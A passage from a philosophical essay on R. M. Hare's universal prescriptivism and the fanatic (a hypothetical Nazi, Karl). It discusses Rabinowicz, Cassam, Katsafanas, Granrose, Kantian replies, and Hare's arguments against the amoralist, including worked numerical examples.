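If Hare was right, against Vendler, that the imagined cases are distinct from the actual one, his argument has a different gap. G. F. Schueler pointed it out in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989, and Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem. Karl wants David dead in the actual case, and he wants to survive in an imagined case in which he is David. Killing David satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second, so Karl has nothing to balance. The motorist who owned the bicycle had to balance his wishes because both were about the same bicycle at the same time.

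Universalizability is supposed to combine the preferences, since Karl needs one judgement for all the cases. As Rabinowicz reads him, Hare proposes to take a preference about one case, extend it to the others, and see whether it is strong enough to prevail there. This works for the motorist, whose preference has a strength of 5 against the cyclist's 2, but it fails when more people are involved.

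In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher wants to cycle to his office on a fine day, but two students waiting there want him to take the car. His preference has a strength of 4, and theirs have strengths of 3 and 2. A utilitarian tells him to drive, because the students' preferences add up to 5. But when the teacher extends his own preference to the cases in which he imagines being each student, he weighs it against only one student's preference at a time. His is stronger each time, so he cycles.

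This would suit Karl. His ideal has a strength of 15, and in each imagined case it is weighed against a single wish to live, with a strength of 10, so it outweighs the wish in all four cases. Because a fanatic wants his ideal more than his own life, his ideal would prevail over any number of victims, provided none of them wanted to live more than he did. The fanatic's position would then be as strong as it was in 1963, when Hare could not answer him.

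Persson suggested that the thinker should pretend not to know which case is actual and treat them all as equally likely. Karl would then expect (15 − 40) ÷ 5 = −5 from the killing and decide against it. But Persson himself saw that this fits badly with the rest of Hare's theory, which requires people to use all the relevant information, and Karl knows that he is Karl. Hare did not want make-believe in moral reasoning, and in 1989 he tried to fill the gap in another way, which Rabinowicz finds quite unsatisfactory.

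In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a solution without pretence. One can write Karl's preferences about the five cases as a list, (+15, −10, −10, −10, −10). To make a moral judgement he needs a list with the same number in every place, (*x*, *x*, *x*, *x*, *x*), and they propose that he should change his preferences as little as possible and so move to the nearest such list. If distance has its ordinary geometrical meaning, he has to make

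(15 − *x*)² + 4(−10 − *x*)²

as small as possible. He does this by taking the average, −5, and so judges that he ought not to kill. In general the average is positive exactly when a utilitarian would approve of the action.

But other ways of measuring distance can give other results. "City-block" distance adds up the differences without squaring them, like the length of a walk along a grid of streets, and for Karl's list it gives the middle value. A third measure uses only the largest difference and gives the point halfway between the two extremes. The table applies all three to Karl and to a heroic Nazi whose desire has a strength of 100, each with four victims who want to live with a strength of 10. A positive number means the killing ought to happen.

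| Measure of distance | Karl (15) | Heroic Nazi (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −5 | +12 |
| City-block | −10 | −10 |
| Largest difference only | +2.5 | +45 |

All three measures treat the five roles alike, so universalizability does not favour any of them. Hare needs the ordinary measure, since the third would permit Karl to kill the family and city-block distance does not reflect how strongly the heroic Nazi feels. Rabinowicz himself finds it puzzling that the utilitarian answer comes from a measure that gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share, and admits he has no explanation. He also asks why people should change their preferences as little as possible, and suggests that larger changes may be harder to make, but even if they are, Karl would not contradict himself by making one.

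Rabinowicz also considers a suggestion from Daniel Elstein. Karl would first turn each preference into a partial "ought" that holds in every case, and then balance these "oughts" against each other. He would have to accept, for example, that David's wish to live counts somewhat against the killing, whoever David is. The balancing then gives the utilitarian answer. Rabinowicz says he does not really know what justifies turning a preference about one case into a partial "ought" about all of them. A Nazi who denies that David's wish counts at all would reject this step.

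### Hare's unfinished business

Karl's ideal is about other people's lives, and Hare never settled whether a moral thinker has to count preferences of this kind. He called the matter "unfinished business" in *Moral Thinking*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who objects to his neighbours' sexual or dietary practices, though he may never become aware of them. Hare was inclined to think that a full account would give weight to all preferences.

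In that case the conditional reflection principle applies to David as well as Karl. If David fully knows how much Karl wants David's family dead, he must come to want, equally strongly, for them to die in the case where he is Karl. Hare can add that David's other preferences outweigh this one. But it is still hard to believe that David must have failed to understand Karl if he has no such wish at all.

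Hare could have limited the preferences that a person commits to endorsing by using "I". The encyclopedia describes a "sympathetic" use of the word, on which I endorse only what a person wants for his own experiences, and an "egocentric" use, which would include the pharaoh Cheops's desire for a big funeral because that desire essentially refers to Cheops himself. Either use would exclude Karl's ideal, so even a heroic Nazi would lose the argument.

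But Hare claimed to derive his theory from the logic of words that people already use, and ordinary usage does not seem to decide between these meanings. If he chose one because it defeats the Nazi, he would be relying on a moral view about which preferences matter.

He also needs to decide how long a preference must last to count fully. If a wish counts twice when two people have it for a day, it seems arbitrary to count it only once when one person has it for two days. But suppose a man was a Nazi for thirty years and repented last month. If duration counts, the ideal he has given up may outweigh his repentance.

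### Logic or psychology?

Hare's principle is most convincing when it concerns suffering. If someone claims to know exactly what a migraine is like but does not mind at all whether he gets one tomorrow, we doubt that he knows. Hare held that suffering, unlike pain, includes a desire to escape it, so nobody can imagine suffering accurately without imagining that desire. Chappell allows that vividly appreciating suffering arguably involves some aversion to it.

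In *Hare and Critics*, Hare made the same claim about preferences in general. He wrote that I have not fully represented another person's situation to myself if I do not feel his preference as intensely as he does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do not feel all their preferences. David may go for weeks without thinking about his wish to live and then spend everything he owns on forged papers. The strength of his wish shows in what he would do, and Karl can know that without feeling anything himself.

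Suppose that Karl can predict what David would give up for another year of life. Karl's hands shake as he describes David's fear, and the description is so exact that David recognizes it. Karl then says that if he is ever in David's position, he should be killed too. Hare has to deny that Karl fully knows what David wants.

Hare could say that Karl's answer proves his ignorance, because nobody counts as fully knowing another person's preference unless he gives it equal weight in what he prescribes. It then follows logically that Karl's standing wish cannot prevail once he fully knows what four people want, but only because Hare has included that result in his definition of full knowledge. Karl can reply that he knows everything there is to know about David, and ask why rationality should require anything more.

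Alternatively, Hare could say that no one could reach Karl's state of mind, because imagining David's fear so well would weaken anyone's commitment to his own ideal. That may be true of nearly everyone, and it would be a good reason to make fanatics imagine their victims. But it is a psychological claim, like his 1963 claim that fanatics are rare, and Karl's position would still be logically consistent.

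Hare himself once described a man who is still free to choose after fully visualizing the consequences of his options. In "Moral Objectivity", an unpublished paper of 1949–50 quoted in the encyclopedia, he imagined being an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp and trying to persuade the commander not to send sick prisoners to work on the railway. He would ask the commander to visualize what each course of action would bring about, until the commander saw what he was choosing. After that, Hare wrote, "I can only leave him to choose". He did not add that a commander who still sent the prisoners out must have failed to visualize their suffering.

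## The censor and the abolitionist: ideals held above interests

Hare's definition of a fanatic covers anyone who holds an ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, and universalizes it consistently. It doesn't require murder or hatred, although the example of Karl makes the fanatic look like a rare monster. Some ordinary people seem to fit this definition, and so do a few whom most of us admire.

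In his 1977 article, Fullinwider considered a majority that would ban pornography to the detriment of a minority who want it. Suppose that Ruth belongs to the majority. She dislikes walking past the shop, but she also thinks that pornography degrades the people who make and buy it, and that it would still do so if she came to enjoy it. When asked to imagine having a customer's tastes, she replies that the law should stop her too.

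Ruth passes the reversal test and the exchange test, so Hare's 1963 argument cannot persuade her any more than it persuades Karl. She is a fanatic by Hare's definition, even though she wants to do nothing worse to her neighbours than close a shop.

Hare could try to exclude Ruth by reading the definition more strictly, so that a fanatic puts his ideal above *any* interest, however great. Ruth would drop the ban if enforcing it led to deaths. But a Nazi may have limits too. Karl might be willing to kill David's family, and to be killed himself if he were in David's position, but he might stop if the killings were going to ruin Germany. He would then not be a fanatic on the strict reading, but Hare's argument would still fail against him, because he can resist it as long as his ideal outranks the interests at stake. Hare therefore needs the looser reading, which includes Ruth.

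### People who put justice first

Fullinwider pointed out that followers of Kant or Rawls would also count as fanatics, because they discount some desires as unjust. A Rawlsian gives no weight to an owner's pleasure in having a slave, rather than weighing it against the slave's misery. Hare (1997), in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, quotes Kant's warning against looking for some advantage in letting a criminal off. A consistent Kantian would punish the criminal even if nobody benefited, and would say the same if he were the criminal.

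Even someone who defends the minority can count as a fanatic. If the majority's desire for a ban outweighs the readers' desire to read, the utilitarian, who adds up desires, will join Ruth in voting for the ban. The Rawlsian who defends the readers' liberty regardless of the total is then the fanatic.

Hare could accept all this, since "fanatic" is his technical term and he may define it as he likes. But the wide definition means that any answer to the Nazi applies to others as well. An argument that forces Karl to treat his ideal as one preference among others also forces the Rawlsian to treat justice that way. If no such argument works, Hare can take less comfort in the thought that fanatics are rare, because people who refuse to trade justice for a larger sum of satisfactions are common.

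### Garrison and the slave owners

Campaigners against slavery were called fanatics in their own lifetimes. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that the abolitionists were waging a war of religious and political fanaticism. Twenty years earlier, in Britain, William Wilberforce had answered the same charge by saying that if feeling the sufferings of his fellow creatures made him a fanatic, he was an incurable one. Katsafanas quotes both men in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019). The radical American abolitionists around William Lloyd Garrison, who demanded immediate and unconditional emancipation, took pride in the name.

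At first, Hare can easily answer that an abolitionist can argue from interests alone, because slaves' interest in being free is far greater than their owners' interest in keeping them. Hare's liberal could join the abolitionist, because he lets people pursue their own ends only where this does not interfere with other people pursuing theirs.

But Garrison argued that Americans who kept slaves were betraying the liberty and justice their own country professed. His demand for emancipation was unconditional, so it did not depend on a comparison of interests. His followers were also willing to suffer for it. In 1842 Stephen Foster stood up uninvited at a meeting and began to lecture against slavery. He ended up at the bottom of a flight of stairs, but he went on to lecture at other meetings, where people attacked him again. If Foster would have demanded emancipation however much it harmed the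 owners and himself, and would still have demanded it if he had been an owner, he was a fanatic by Hare's definition.

Cassam, in *Fanaticism*, rejects this result. He finds two conditions for being a fanatic in Hare's 1963 account. A fanatic is willing to trample on other people's interests and ideals in pursuit of his own ideals, and he is willing to sacrifice his own interests to those ideals. Someone who meets only the first condition is a bully. Cassam admits that the abolitionists were happy to trample on the interests of slave owners, but replies that nobody has a duty to respect an interest in owning people. He therefore adds that the fanatic's contempt for others must be unwarranted and his ideals "perverted", by which he means morally objectionable.

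Cassam also describes how fanatics think. They are certain of things that are doubtful or false, refuse to think critically about their ideals, and regard every compromise as a betrayal. Garrison, by contrast, admitted he was unsure of some of his opinions and invited discussion that might change them. He was a pacifist who believed that persuasion could awaken even a slaveholder's conscience, and he would work with people who disagreed with him if he did not have to give up a principle. Even his refusal to moderate his demands was partly tactical, because the more he asked for, the more people would have to concede to meet him halfway. Cassam concludes that Garrison was a radical, someone who wants rapid and sweeping change and will go outside normal politics to get it.

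This is a convincing portrait of Garrison, but it does not repair Hare's definition. By the time of *Moral Thinking*, Hare held that one can be fanatical even about sound moral opinions, and that a person's attitude to his principles matters, not their content. He would probably have called an imagined colleague of Garrison's a fanatic if the man never doubted himself and refused every alliance. Cassam would call this man a fanatic only in a weak sense, because his ideal was good. Cassam's verdict is closer to how most people would describe him, but it relies on a moral judgement about slavery. Karl would agree that fanatics have perverted ideals but deny that he is a fanatic.

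In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare himself wrote that people become really dangerous when they turn from selfishness to spreading "perverted" ideals. Cassam argues that the content of a fanatic's ideal is connected to the fanatic's attitude, because nobody can be a Nazi and oppose trampling on other people. That is true of Nazism, but Ruth could keep her ideal unchanged and only write pamphlets.

### Where an interest ends and an ideal begins

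All these verdicts depend on being able to tell an ideal from an interest, which Berki denies we can do. He agrees with Hare that one should distinguish the liberal from the fanatic, but he thinks Hare bases this distinction on a rigid and untenable division between interests and ideals.

Hare's definitions support this. In *Freedom and Reason*, a person has an interest if there is something he wants or may want, or something that is a means to it. He has an ideal if he thinks of some kind of thing as pre-eminently good within a larger class. Ruth wants the ban, so by these definitions she has an interest in it as well as an ideal. The same is true of anyone with an ideal, if Hare is right that holding one sincerely means wanting the world to conform to it.

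Interests can also contain ideals. Hare includes the freedom to pursue varying ideals among the interests that the Nazis trampled on. One customer of the shop may simply want a magazine. Another may think that adults ought to choose their own reading, and what the ban takes from him can't be described without mentioning that ideal.

Hare has a better way to make the distinction. He says the extreme fascist thinks something ought to exist whether or not anybody wants it, including himself if his tastes change. We can therefore ask people whether they want a thing to happen even if they later stop wanting it. The trumpeter doesn't want to go on playing jazz once he is tired of it, but Ruth wants the ban to hold even at a time when she might enjoy what it forbids.

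This question separates the clear cases well, but it does not separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. St Francis wanted poverty for himself, and presumably wanted to stay poor even if he came to like comfort. A father wants his daughter to have the birthday party *she* would enjoy, and would change the plans if her tastes changed. He may also want her to stay honest when it becomes difficult, whatever she wants by then. Moral Apologetics counts a wish of this last kind, that people we love should not abandon their virtue, as an ideal preference. Most parents have such wishes and would see them as part of caring about their children.

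The liberal has ideals too. R. M. Hare's son John, whose view Moral Apologetics summarizes, argues that commitment to morality is itself an ideal if a person prefers that everyone should live morally whether or not she goes on preferring it. R. M. Hare's liberal surely wants tolerance to survive any change in his own tastes. R. M. Hare could answer that the liberal's ideal tells him to consider everyone's interests, so he never puts it above all of them. This difference is real, but it lies in what the two ideals recommend. Berki likewise concludes that one can explain the difference between liberal and fanatic only in substantive terms.

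Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, makes a similar criticism but keeps Hare's division. Norton says that ideals are inherently universalizable, while interests and desires are not. B wants to collect his debt but may be unable to want the same for every creditor, so in his case the requirement to universalize can separate a moral claim from a mere wish. An idealist is ready from the start to apply his ideal to everybody, so the requirement gives no way to choose between ideals, and Hare has to rely on "fortunate contingent facts" about what people happen to want.

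Norton's claim is right about ideals that name no individual, but it is slightly too strong, because an ideal of German supremacy fails the universalizability requirement if it is about Germany as such. Philippa Foot, one of Hare's critics, wrote about men whom the Nazis captured for opposing them. Their letters showed that they could still enjoy life, but they accepted their suffering and did not give way. Universalizability does not distinguish these men from a Nazi who is equally willing to die. Norton also goes too far in saying that, in Hare's theory, nobody can judge the fanatic morally. Anyone may condemn Karl and universalize the condemnation, although Hare's theory does not show that Karl must agree.

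### Treating persons as ends

If the form of an ideal does not distinguish Garrison from Karl, one can add a condition on its content. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* objects that Hare adopted only the parts of Kant's ethics that look logically respectable. He left out the idea that moral agents are ends in themselves, and with it Kant's view that morality consists in ideal relationships between people that go far beyond rational self-interest or convenient mutual adjustment. Kant's principle is that one should never treat the humanity in any person, oneself included, merely as a means.

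This principle handles the abolitionist and the Nazi much better than Hare's definition does. An owner uses his slave as a tool, so Garrison is defending persons as ends, while Karl treats David's life as an obstacle to remove. The censor is harder to place. Ruth can say that pornography turns people into instruments of someone else's pleasure, but a customer can answer that she is overruling the choices of adults. We cannot decide between them from Kant's words alone.

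A Kantian could argue that Karl must accept the principle because each of us regards his own existence as an end in itself, everybody else does so on the same grounds, and each must therefore recognize the others as ends. This works well against a selfish man, who claims a standing for himself that he denies to David. But Karl claims no such standing, since he offers his own life for the ideal as readily as he takes David's and so treats himself as a means too. The Kantian argument therefore lacks its first premise in Karl's case, much as Hare's own argument lacked a premise when it depended on Karl's refusing his own death.

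Defenders of Kant reply that Karl values his own rational agency just by choosing ends and acting on them. Karl can answer that his ideal's worth does not come from his choosing it, since he thinks the ideal would be correct even if he had never been born. He therefore need not treat his power of choice, or David's, as the source of anything's value.

Hare thought that a utilitarian could accept the principle. In *RM Hare considers the principle of ends*, an extract from his 1997 chapter on Kant, he takes it to mean that we should help to satisfy people's rational preferences. He says he does not understand the objection that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, since they know as well as anyone that different people are involved. If Hare has understood Kant correctly, the principle repeats the demand that Karl count David's preferences equally, which Karl has already refused.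 If Kant meant something stronger, which protects David however the preferences add up, Karl has even more reason to refuse it. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare had used Kant's phrase "kingdom of ends" for the liberal's good society, but he presented it as the liberal's ideal and did not claim that logic requires the Nazi to accept it.

### Granrose and the needs of society

In 1972 John T. Granrose proposed building content into the concept of morality. He criticized Hare for giving no good and sufficient reason to reject the ideals of Nazis and other racists, and argued instead from what he called a material or social concept of morality. A formal concept like Hare's covers only the form a moral judgement must have. A material concept also covers morality's purpose or content, and a social concept locates these in people's life together. Under a concept of this kind, an ideal that requires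 some members of society to murder others is not a moral ideal at all.

Granrose thought that his argument "wins by default", because the fanatic has no rational counterargument. Bayles (1976) replied in *Ideals and the Concept of Morality* that the fanatic does have one. He discussed only racists.

Granrose wins by default only if the racist has no reply, and the racist has at least two. He can accept that morality serves society and then dispute who belongs to it. The Nazi state had laws against theft and murder, and it began by depriving Jews of citizenship. If Granrose answers that everyone who lives in a country belongs to its society, he is making a moral claim that the racist denies. The racist can also accept Granrose's definition of "moral" and ask why he should prefer morality in that sense to racial purity. He can ask this without proving that his own ideal is right.

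The social concept may also exclude the wrong people. Slave societies have lasted for centuries, so slavery does not make life in society impossible, and Calhoun could say with some plausibility that Garrison was the greater threat to their society. Censors have often argued that no society survives without common standards of decency. Granrose could reply that he means a society worth having, which serves all its members, but he would then need an ideal of society to judge other ideals by.

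### Sacred values

Katsafanas argues that some ways of holding a value are defective because they promote a pathology, even if the value is neither false nor incoherent. He does not try to refute fanatics.

Katsafanas begins with a view he finds in Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant, on which a fanatic is someone who is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, will not subject it to rational criticism, and believes that something beyond reason supports it. He objects that a tolerant Pope or a Buddhist sage may meet all three conditions to a high degree. (Kant called Taoists fanatics, and Nietzsche said the same of Kant.) Such people are "true believers", but they are not violent or intolerant.

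Katsafanas adds four conditions. The fanatic has *sacred values*, which he will not question, compromise or weigh against anything else. He needs to treat them as sacred to hold his personality together. He thinks a value loses its standing if other people do not accept it. And he identifies with a group that shares his sacred values. Such a person easily comes to see dissenters as a threat to himself, so he is disposed to violence, though he need not commit any.

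The third of these conditions helps compare the censor and the abolitionist. Katsafanas distinguishes the standing of a value from its realization. A woman who values the natural environment needs other people's help to preserve it, but its worth does not depend on their agreement. A man who opposes same-sex marriage may admit that it will not prevent any traditional weddings but still feel that it makes traditional marriage less sacred. Garrison resembles the environmentalist, since slavery would not end until the owners let their slaves go. Ruth could resemble either the environmentalist or the opponent of same-sex marriage. If she is worried about the people who work in pornography, she wants to prevent a harm. If she feels that her own standards of decency mean less while the shop is open, she meets one of the conditions for fanaticism.

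Katsafanas's main example is very unlike Hare's Nazi. In 1880 a Boston medical journal reported on Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier who believed that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. Freeman stabbed his daughter to death and told his fellow Adventists that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled and said that nobody knows how long a "day" is in scripture. Because Freeman relied on the false belief that his daughter would be resurrected, Hare could have said that he had not faced the facts.

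Karl has no such belief to lose. He may also be a man of settled character who belongs to no party, likes a good argument, and thinks his ideal would be just as correct if nobody else accepted it. In that case he is not a fanatic in Katsafanas's sense, and the diagnosis does not apply to him. If he does meet the conditions, he can accept the diagnosis and keep the ideal. Katsafanas himself compares such a person to a husband who believes, out of jealousy, that his wife is unfaithful. The husband may still be right, and Karl will say the same about himself.

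One of Katsafanas's remarks comes closer to distinguishing the liberal's ideal from the Nazi's. He suggests that a person who wholeheartedly treats freedom from coercion as sacred will not force it on others, so this value is hard to hold fanatically. Garrison, who rejected all government based on force, seems to have held something like it. Nazism does not restrain its followers in this way. But Karl can hold an ideal that lends itself to fanaticism without contradicting himself, so he would need some other reason to exchange it for a gentler one.

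### What an added premise can do

Hare could make much the same reply to Cassam, Granrose and the Kantians. If they say that Karl's ideal is perverted, that morality must serve everyone in a society, or that David is an end in himself, they assume the moral view that Karl rejects. Hare refused in 1963 to pass off a moral principle as logic, and his caution was justified here. Katsafanas's diagnosis does not assume that view, because it is a claim about psychology, but for the same reason it does not show that Karl's ideal is wrong.

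The reply is decisive against anyone who claims, as Granrose apparently did, to have found an argument that Karl must accept, but it is much less damaging to someone who only wants to say why Karl is wrong. Cassam can explain the difference between Garrison and a Nazi to anybody who already thinks slavery and murder are evil, even if the Nazi rejects that premise. Hare can hardly object to adding premises, since his later answers to the fanatic depend on giving everyone's preferences equal weight, which Karl rejects for the same reason.

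Garrison looked for opponents who already accepted the premise. He told Americans who professed liberty and justice for all that they could not also keep slaves, an argument Hare would have recognized. To be consistent, a slave owner had to either free his slaves or deny, as Calhoun did in the Senate in 1848, that all men are born free and equal.

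## The amoralist, who makes no moral judgements

A slave owner who wanted neither to free his slaves nor to deny that all men are born free could also have avoided making any moral claim. He could have said that he meant to keep his slaves, and then declined to discuss whether he or anybody else ought to. Someone who does this consistently is an amoralist. Hare discusses the amoralist alongside the fanatic in the chapter "Fanaticism and Amoralism" of *Moral Thinking*.

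Hare's arguments refute neither the fanatic nor the amoralist. The fanatic says "ought" and accepts everything that follows, while the amoralist never says "ought" with prescriptive force and so isn't committed to anything by it.

The creditor B can be either a fanatic or an amoralist. As a fanatic, he says "I ought to put A into prison" and does not resist when C has him arrested. As an amoralist, he says only "I will put A into prison". This expresses an intention about one man, and it is consistent with intending to use any means that work to stop C from putting B into prison. Similarly, two people bidding for the same house can each intend to get it and to keep the other from getting it without contradicting themselves.

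The amoralist therefore doesn't need unusual desires. Hare could say of fanatics that few people care more about an ideal than about their own lives. But B, as an amoralist, wants what most creditors want, his money and his liberty.

The amoralist doesn't have to keep silent. As Lebon reports, *Moral Thinking* also allows people to use the moral words only for judgements of indifference, such as "it is not the case that I ought to let A off". Universalizability applies to this judgement too, so B has to add that it is not the case that C ought to let B off. But this doesn't prescribe that C imprison him, and he can go on hiding from C.

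In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare pointed out that a man who makes no moral judgements gives up the protection of morality for his own interests. If B is an amoralist and C has him arrested, B can beg, bargain or call a lawyer, but he cannot sincerely say that C ought not to do it. If he does, he has made a moral judgement, and Hare can ask him about A again. In practice B may lose little. C may have principles against imprisoning debtors, which would protect B even if B has none, and B can always say "you ought not to do this" without meaning it.

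Some amoralists are hard to recognize because they still use moral language. Hare held that moral judgements are *overriding*, meaning they take precedence over any other imperatives the speaker accepts. *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* gives the example of Captain Bligh, who thinks he has a moral obligation to have a sailor flogged and must put this above his aesthetic obligation not to sully the Pacific air with the man's groans. A different captain might say, "Morally I ought to spare him, but discipline matters more to me than morality." If he says this after thinking it through, then on Hare's account he has not made a moral judgement in the full sense, and he belongs with the amoralists.

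### An opponent who makes no moves

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare compares arguing with an amoralist to playing chess against an opponent who makes no moves. Nobody can beat such an opponent, but he has not won or found a fault in the rules either. Hare's theory was about what people commit themselves to when they make moral judgements, so in 1963 he could admit that it did not apply to people who make none. The fanatic is a more embarrassing opponent because he follows all the rules and Hare still cannot defeat him.

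Comparing the amoralist to a man who refuses to play chess is fair as a point about argument, but the man who refuses to play does nothing to anyone else, whereas B sends A to prison.

By 1981 Hare had more reason to want to rule out amoralism, since only the amoralist still escaped his argument. But he also needed amoralism to remain possible, because he still held that no imperative follows from facts alone. Suppose that anyone who knew the facts about David's family would be rationally required to judge that people ought to spare them. Those facts would then force a rational person to accept "Let me spare them", and Hare would have derived an imperative from facts about what people want. He avoids this by holding that the facts determine only which moral judgement a rational person will make *if* he makes one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no "is" entails an "ought"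 even in Hare's final theory, because anyone can decline to make moral judgements.

The amoralist does not accept "Let me spare them" in any words. He may even deny that he ought to spare them, as a judgement of indifference, and no fact about the family contradicts him. His silence therefore differs from that of a man who accepts that all whales are mammals, and that the animal in front of him is a whale, but refuses to say the word "mammal". That man still believes that the animal belongs to a species that suckles its young, so he accepts the conclusion in other words, and his refusal does not show that it fails to follow.

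Hare himself warned other philosophers that people might leave morality in this way. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* quotes his 1968 review of a book by G. J. Warnock, who wanted to tie the word "moral" to a particular content. Hare imagined "morality" in a showcase, with labels telling people that they could not be making a moral judgement if they disagreed. The passers-by might still care deeply about how to live, he wrote, but reply, "We don't believe in making moral judgements."

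Hare would deny that his later theory invites this reply, since he claimed to build no content into the word "ought". But someone with other ideals may not care how Hare reached his conclusion. If they learn that they can't use "ought" rationally without becoming a utilitarian, they have a reason to stop using it.

Karl has a reason to stop making moral judgements. Suppose that Hare's 1981 argument is sound, and that Karl can no longer judge that David's family ought to die. He now wishes to be spared in the imagined cases in which he is a member of that family, but he had to treat those cases like the actual one only because he was making a moral judgement. If he makes none, that wish does not compete with his wish that the family die. He can want others to spare him if he is ever in David's position, and still kill David.

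If Karl goes on prescribing death for everyone of a certain ancestry in every possible case, Hare can say that he is still moralizing and merely avoiding moral words. To be an amoralist, Karl has to limit his prescriptions to people who actually exist and stop claiming that such people ought to die. He is then no longer a fanatic in Hare's sense, but David's family are in as much danger as before.

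### What to teach a child for the child's own good

Hare could not give the amoralist a moral reason to start making moral judgements, because only someone who already made them would accept it. He therefore argues in the next chapter of *Moral Thinking* that amoralism is imprudent.

Lebon points out that a selfish person would most like everyone else to be moral while he alone acts selfishly. His second choice would be for everyone to be moral, himself included, and his last would be for nobody to be. It seems he can have his first choice unless his selfishness makes other people selfish too.

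Hare concedes that an omniscient and omnipotent "arch-demon" would behave morally only when doing so served its interests. But human beings cannot work out how every action would affect their interests, and they would often be wrong if they tried. They mostly act on settled dispositions, so Hare thinks the real choice is between a generally moral character and a generally self-interested one.

To find out which is more prudent, Hare asks what principles we would teach a child if we cared only about that child's good. He had already said that an archangel would bring up children on firm moral principles for the good of everyone, and he now argues that someone who considered only the child's interests would teach the same principles.

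One of Hare's reasons is that crime does not pay. Another is that people who do not love others live less happily among them. The British Academy's memoir of Hare quotes a later, warmer version of this second point, where he says that mutual love and affection require the right dispositions, which are therefore "the condition of both happiness and morality".

Hare rejects the alternative of teaching the child to be honest only when other people are likely to find out, because he thinks nobody can have a disposition to follow moral principles just as far as social approval requires. It is also much easier to seem honest by being honest than by pretending. A child who pretended would have to remember which lies he had told to whom, judge correctly every time whether anyone was watching, and hide his real attitude from his closest friends.

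To illustrate the argument, suppose that a man has 100 chances a year to cheat, each worth 1 to him. Other people will discover 5 of these frauds, and he will lose 40 each time.

| Character | Frauds | Discoveries | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch-demon, who knows which frauds are safe | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Cheat who cannot tell which are safe | 100 | 5 | −100 |
| Honest man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat who recognizes 4 of the 5 dangerous chances | 96 | 1 | 56 |

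Honesty is much better than indiscriminate cheating, which is the comparison Hare needs. But a cheat who is fairly good at spotting danger, as many people are, can do better than the honest man without being an arch-demon. Hare can answer that the table leaves out the strain of pretending and the loss of real friendship. If these amount to a loss of more than 56 a year for the skilful cheat, honesty is again the better choice. The size of the loss depends on the person and on his friends.

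### The kind neighbour who cheats on his taxes

Lebon agrees that if we brought up a child for his own good, we would not raise him to be a criminal. We would teach him to obey the law, to avoid what society condemns, and to be loyal to his family and friends, but not to risk his life for a stranger. This falls far short of the principles that Hare's critical thinking recommends. Lebon thinks that people tend to treat members of their own country, race or community very well and outsiders badly, and that the child would probably do best to behave the same way.

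This objection is especially damaging because Hare's opponent is a Nazi. A German parent in 1938 who cared only about his son's well-being would not have taught him to hide Jews. Lebon observes that where conventional morality differs from utilitarian morality, society gives people extra reasons to do what Hare considers wrong. The law and public opinion, which usually support Hare's argument from prudence, would then count against it.

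Utilitarianism may also require someone to give up any amount of his own happiness, and perhaps his life, if others gain more. Hare tries to soften this by saying that only people with a "vocation" for saintly deeds need undertake them, because too many people would abandon morality altogether if its standards were too high. Lebon replies that this makes sense for people who can only take their principles ready-made, but not for those who can think critically. If such a person works out that he ought to give half his money to charity, he cannot excuse himself by saying he has no vocation for it, just as he could not excuse lying by saying he has no vocation for telling the truth.

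Lebon points out that if the rest of Hare's theory is correct, logic already excludes every moral code except utilitarianism, so Hare only has to show that utilitarianism is more prudent than amoralism, not that it is more prudent than other moral codes. However, an amoralist can still behave decently. He can keep his promises because he wants people to trust him, and be kind to his children because he loves them, without judging that he ought to. Most of the benefits that Hare promises come from such habits and affections, and it is not clear what moral judgements would add to them.

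Lebon gives the example of a self-employed man who understates his income and may benefit from acting immorally. Lebon says this is common among the self-employed, few people condemn it, and the man runs little risk for a large benefit. If the man claims that he is doing what he morally ought to, Hare can accuse him of misusing the word. But if he only asks what is best for himself, he has found a correct answer. He makes no logical mistake by asking that question instead of what he morally ought to do, so Hare cannot claim that rationality is simply on the side of morality.

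Lebon admits that his criticisms rest on unverified opinions about empirical matters. Hare's argument does too. Neither had followed the lives of honest people and tax dodgers to see who was happier. But Hare's claim is harder to establish, because he says that the same character is best both for the individual and for everyone taken together, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this were true in every society.

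### When prudence has nothing to work on

Even if moral people are usually happier, an individual amoralist may have good reason to think himself an exception. A powerful man has less to fear from discovery than the rest of us. If the cheat who cannot tell safe frauds from dangerous ones loses only 1 by each discovery instead of 40, he gains 95 a year, as much as the arch-demon, without becoming any cleverer. Someone who can act in secret gets the same advantage, since other people discover few or none of his frauds.

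Hare could say that such people still miss the pleasures of friendship. Some of them do, but a powerful man may value his friends and treat only strangers badly. He may also be too old to be trained to be honest, and learning that his parents would have done him a favour by training him would not make him honest.

The argument is even weaker against a person who does not care what happens to him. Hare asks what we would teach a child for the child's own good, and the answer gives an adult a reason to be moral only if he wants his own good. If he does not mind being lonely, poor or dead, he can accept Hare's proof that amoralism will make him all three and still remain an amoralist.

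The objection that a rational person has to care about his own future relies on a demand about what to want for its own sake, which nobody can derive from a rule against contradicting oneself. That demand would also fit badly with Hare's 1963 defence of the freedom to want anything.

Another reply is to count everything a person wants as part of his interest, so that prudence means satisfying as many of his desires as possible, including those about other people. Lebon discusses this wider sense of prudence and notes that some desires about other people are malevolent. Even a man who is indifferent to his own comfort then has interests, but they may not serve Hare's purpose. Karl wants David's family dead more than he wants to live. If both desires count, it is prudent for him to kill the family even if he dies as a result. Counting only what he wants for himself would make it prudent to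 stay alive, but he has never put his own life first.

Hare meant to answer Karl with logic as long as Karl made moral judgements, and to give him a prudential reason to keep making them. Even if the logic is sound, it applies to Karl only while he makes moral judgements, and he can stop without contradicting himself. Warning him that he will suffer for stopping is unlikely to persuade him, since he was already willing to die.

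## Caligula and other consistent agents with strange or cruel aims

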